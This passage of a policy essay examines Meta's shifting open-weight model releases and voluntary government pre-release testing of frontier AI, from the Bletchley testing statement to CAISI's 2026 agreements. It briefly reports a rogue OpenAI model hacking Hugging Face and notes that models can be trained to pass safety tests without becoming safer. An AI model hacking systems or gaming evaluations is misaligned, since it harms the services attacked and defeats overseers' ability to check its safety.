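By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also sounded more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, to raise new safety concerns, and that he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Over the following year Meta released both open and proprietary models, and Fortune (2026) judged that its commitment to open weights had become less clear.

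Meta announced the first of a new family of models in *Introducing Muse Spark* in April 2026. According to Patience (2026) in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Meta launched version 1.2 with closed weights at the start of August and five days later promised to publish the weights. On the same day as that promise, it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. It also announced that an independent board would have a role in decisions about releasing models.

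In an essay published that day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quoted his warning that everyone would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments, or AI itself, controlled superintelligence. This is Clegg's argument about clammy hands on a larger scale. But Zuckerberg now wants to share Meta's models because they will be so powerful, which no longer fits with Clegg's other defence in 2023, that they were safe to share because they were stupid.

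A balance of power makes people safer only if defenders can keep up with attackers. There is some evidence that open models help defenders keep up with cyberattacks. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Biological attacks are harder to keep up with, because an engineered virus could spread around the world long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine, even if every laboratory had the same AI as the attacker.

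Meta also has commercial reasons for openness. Patience sees it as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. Zuckerberg's essay defended *distillation*, training one model on the output of a stronger one, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden people to use the model's output to train rival language models.

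Meta followed through with an open release on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, built for coding and long autonomous tasks. It runs on two high-end desktop computers. Many developers can use it free, under a licence with some commercial limits. People can download the weights through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, whereas in 2023 Meta was the only one of the four companies giving such weights away.

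The company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and found that it met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but left the full evaluation report for later. A company could still withdraw a closed model if such a report contained a worrying finding.

Meta has not promised to open every model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version it had released in September. She also noted that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models.

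The strongest open-weight models now come from China. In August BNN Bloomberg named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the leaders and said they rivalled the top American systems. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the newly released Muse Spark Open only the most capable *American* open-weight model. Clegg's T-junction argument is stronger than it was in 2023, since Meta would prevent little by withholding a model when people can already download a better one. The argument would no longer apply if Meta took the lead.

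## Testing by governments before release

AI companies test their own models before releasing them, whether or not they publish the weights. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), given six days after Bletchley, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs two reasons why he thought this was no longer enough. He said that companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately, and that competition would cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had the only significant chatbot of its kind, but with rivals in the market, every extra month of testing would delay a product that customers were waiting for.

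The governments and companies at Bletchley gave their answer in the testing statement of 2 November 2023.

### The testing statement, clause by clause

Under the statement, published by the UK government, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which they could fulfil without running any tests themselves. Each government's role covers models developed in its own country. The US role therefore covered models from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, while Britain had some claim to a role covering Google's models because DeepMind was based in London.

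The testing is meant to cover threats to national security and public safety, and significant harms to society. Clegg's worry about elections would fit the last of these. Clifford, however, told the MPs that the companies had agreed to testing for "the most extreme risks", which is narrower.

The statement calls for testing before and after deployment but does not specify how long before. A company that gave testers access the day before a launch would have complied with this wording.

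Governments plan to share the results with other countries where the company will deploy the model, when they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". China took no part in this session. Clifford explained that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". That reasoning is much weaker now, because people all over the world can download the strongest Chinese models.

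The statement does not require companies to hand over their models. It includes no deadline, penalty or power to stop a release, and it does not contain the word "access". One clause preserves governments' existing responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but it adds no new power, and Britain had no AI law to use instead. Britain set the firmest target, which was for its own institute to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

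Sunak has described the agreement in stronger terms. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In 2026, on Tools and Weapons, he recalled the companies agreeing to share their models with the new institutes before deployment. Clifford also told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access, and referred them to the statement, which contains no such promise.

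The companies may have promised more in the closed session than the governments wrote down. Clifford said that the three leading frontier laboratories had separately agreed in the summer to give Britain access, and that the two sides were still negotiating the complicated contracts. Sunak uses the same phrase for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His later description fits those agreements better than it fits the statement. The statement is the only public record of what Amazon, Meta and Microsoft agreed to that day.

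The arrangement was not binding. Clifford said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he thought they had entered it in good faith. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, Sunak expected that governments would probably need binding requirements eventually, but he wanted to move quickly without laws first.

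Clifford also said that testers should get a model in whatever form the public will get it. They can test a chatbot as a chatbot, but they must be able to retrain a model if customers will be able to, and they need the full model if the company plans to publish its weights. Britain had not asked the three laboratories for their weights, because those companies did not give them to the public. Meta did publish weights, so the same principle would require it to give testers the full models.

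### What the four companies wanted

Microsoft went furthest. In September 2023, seven weeks before the summit, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023) endorsed a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an independent oversight body to license AI models according to their risk. Smith also wanted some data centres to be licensed. Any AI system controlling critical infrastructure would have to run in a licensed data centre, where the operator could step in if the system's own safety brake failed. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud providers, which in sensitive cases would have to know who their customers were. Smith admitted that many important details remained to be worked out.

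Microsoft called for "globally coordinated" licensing of highly capable frontier models in its October reply to the British government. Licensed companies would keep regulators informed about their evaluations, so that both could act quickly on a worrying result.

Microsoft already tested models privately before release, through a Deployment Safety Board it set up with OpenAI in 2021. A model that crosses a capability threshold agreed by the two companies goes to the board before its first release or before either company builds it into something new. Their staff document the model's risks, how they measured them and what they did about them, including results from adversarial tests and sometimes from outside evaluators. GPT-4 went through this review. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, because a chatbot with filters and a search engine attached can behave differently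 from the model alone.

The steps are much like a licensing authority's, with a threshold, a file of evidence and a decision before release. But both companies on the board make money when a model comes out. An outside regulator would not have that interest, so Microsoft's critics have good reason to prefer its public proposal to the board's review.

Google DeepMind favoured an "assurance ecosystem", an industry of independent organisations that test and certify models, and it welcomed government help in starting one. It was also working to give selected researchers access to models, together with the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. It did not ask for licences in its reply.

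DeepMind acknowledged that testing has limits. Developers can train a model to pass a test without making it safer. Some realistic tests, such as having people use a model in a biology laboratory, face legal and practical obstacles. Test scores also can't settle how safe is "safe enough", which DeepMind called a normative decision that someone has to take "in a legitimate way". DeepMind could have made more of this point as an argument for government involvement, because a company's internal committee has a weak claim to decide alone if the question is partly how much risk the public should bear.

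In its reply to the UK government, Amazon called the measurement of capabilities "an evolving science". It wanted researchers first to agree on what a capability is, better understand how capabilities relate to risk, and find provable ways to limit what an AI system can do. This was reasonable in 2023, since it would be unwise to attach heavy legal penalties to a test that nobody trusts. But a company deciding by itself whether to release a model has to rely on the same immature science. Selipsky commended the launch of the British institute and promised to collaborate with government, but did not say what access Amazon would give.

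Testing before release does not fit well with Clegg's preference for regulating how AI is used, because testers examine a model before anyone has used it. He gave the institute a correspondingly modest welcome in the UK government's press notice, hoping that it would help to develop "effective and workable benchmarks", which are standard tests that companies can also run. Smith, in the same notice, praised the institute for having "its own testing capacity".

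### One model under two systems

Imagine a company in California that plans to launch a new model in the United States and Britain on 1 March.

Suppose that, under the testing statement, American officials ask a company in January for a model it plans to release on 1 March. The company can give them access for two months or two days, or refuse. If it agrees, the testers might find that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. The American government plans to share such a finding with Britain if it judges that it can do so safely. The British institute may then ask to run its own tests, but the company can refuse. British ministers can put pressure on the company or warn hospitals, but the company can still release the model on schedule.

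Under Microsoft's proposal, the company would legally need a licence to deploy the model, and perhaps to build it, since the proposal also covered development. A regulator would see the finding about hospitals and could withhold the licence until the company fixed the problem.

Microsoft did not make clear whether an American licence would be enough for Britain. "Globally coordinated" could mean one decision that everybody accepts, or separate decisions by regulators who share their evidence. The value of a licence would also depend on the quality of the tests behind it. If the testers missed the attack on hospitals, the model would go on sale with official approval, which might make customers less careful with it.

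### Whether licences would protect big companies

A common objection is that the largest companies welcome this kind of oversight because it keeps smaller rivals out. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warns ministers about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The peers thought developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them, and wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

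A company needs lawyers, evaluations and strong security to get a licence, and Microsoft can afford these more easily than a start-up can. Voluntary testing has a different weakness, because an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to be gentle with them. Sunak told Smith that the British institute won the laboratories' trust partly because they knew it wasn't using the tests "as a stick to beat them".

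The main reply is that Microsoft wanted licences only for highly capable frontier models, which very few companies can build. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that its successors would receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. A company spending $600 million to $6 billion on a model can afford a licence application. On this view, the market is concentrated because training is expensive, and licensing would make little difference to that.

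That works as long as the threshold for a licence rises as the most advanced models improve. If lawmakers fix it at a certain level of capability, smaller companies will start to need licences as the cost of reaching that level falls. Raising the threshold would exempt those companies, but their models would be no less dangerous than the earlier, more expensive ones.

The reply also doesn't address Smith's licensed data centres. A rule that sends developers to licensed providers could bring business to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Meta would have had the most to lose, because a company that publishes its models' weights can't know who is using them. The objection therefore seems fairly weak as a defence of start-ups at the frontier, but stronger when applied to the cloud business and open models.

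### Promises and access after Bletchley

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, all four companies were among the 16 organisations that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

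This went beyond the testing statement, which had no provision for stopping a release. But each company would decide for itself whether a model was too risky to release. The signatories agreed only that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have theirs in the United States, so Britain had no special role in evaluating their models, although it had started the process.

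In April 2024, Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asked the government whether the British institute had seen forthcoming models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park" and whether developers had made the changes it requested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024).

A month later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, at suggestions that some developers had not provided access. It called on the next government to name any that had refused and publish their reasons. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also wanted to know which models the institute had tested, what it had found and whether developers had changed anything as a result.

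The MPs thought a refusal would break the Bletchley agreement. That is true of the agreement as Sunak and Clifford described it, but it is much harder to show from the published text. The MPs also relied on suggestions and did not accuse any company by name.

TIME confirmed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* that Google DeepMind had not given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before deploying it in March 2025. Google replied that it had shared the model with the institute, but it evidently did so after the launch. In their letter, the lawmakers also complained that Google had released the model without details of its safety testing.

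Neither the testing statement nor the Seoul commitments required Google to give Britain early access to a model. Google was more open to criticism over the missing details, because at Seoul it had committed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, although the text set no date for doing so.

Ministers have since described a good deal of testing but disclosed little about it. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a question about making tests compulsory by saying that the institute worked with developers voluntarily, before and after release, and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The total doesn't show how many of those tests came early enough to affect a launch.

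The following January, an MP noted that DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether Meta and three other developers had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public still can't tell from the government's answers whether Meta cooperates.

In May 2026 Narayan listed the government's three main measures in Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*: the institute, a wider assurance industry and "robust regulation at the point of use". DeepMind had asked for the wider assurance industry in 2023, and regulation at the point of use is close to what Clegg preferred, but the list does not include the licence Microsoft had proposed.

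American testing is voluntary too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is responsible for it. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements, dated 5 May 2026, allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

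Developers may hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. This goes further than Clifford's rule of testing what the public gets. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024. Neither Amazon nor Meta was part of the May announcement.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to restrict their sale. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help companies comply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Sunak, who passed no AI law as prime minister, told Smith that the European approach was too top-down for a technology at such an early stage.

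### Smith's return to Bletchley

When Smith and Sunak spoke in May 2026, Anthropic was still holding back Mythos but was letting selected users and the American government test it. No American law required this. Smith attributed it largely to persuasion by the White House and to "good people stopping to think". He said the arrangement might work "for the month of May", but that few people would expect it to scale if it relied on good nature and on one government catching a problem in time. He suggested returning to what everyone had discussed at Bletchley.

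Sunak agreed that governments probably couldn't continue case by case. At a minimum, he wanted a threshold to determine which developers the rules cover, and an independent expert body, preferably linked to government, to assess their models before release. This was a partial move away from relying on voluntary cooperation, although he spoke of guidelines and guardrails and did not propose a licence.

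Smith also worried that companies would have to repeat the process in every country. A bank such as Barclays might end up using one model in Britain and a different one in the United States. He preferred the system that governments created for commercial aviation towards the end of the Second World War, in which a manufacturer has a new aircraft tested and certified in one country and the others accept the result. Sunak had hoped that the AI institutes would come to trust each other's work in the same way.

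Smith did not mention licences in the conversation, but an airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, so the comparison brings him close to his 2023 position. One problem with it is that aviation authorities broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, whereas DeepMind complained in 2023 that AI had no settled standards for testing. Another is that an aircraft stays much the same after certification, while developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools, so somebody would have to decide which changes require a new test.

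Sunak pointed out that the frontier models come from the United States, and that European governments increasingly worry about Washington using their dependence on American technology as leverage. Mutual recognition of certificates would mostly mean other countries relying on American tests. CAISI has already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and a later administration could change them again.
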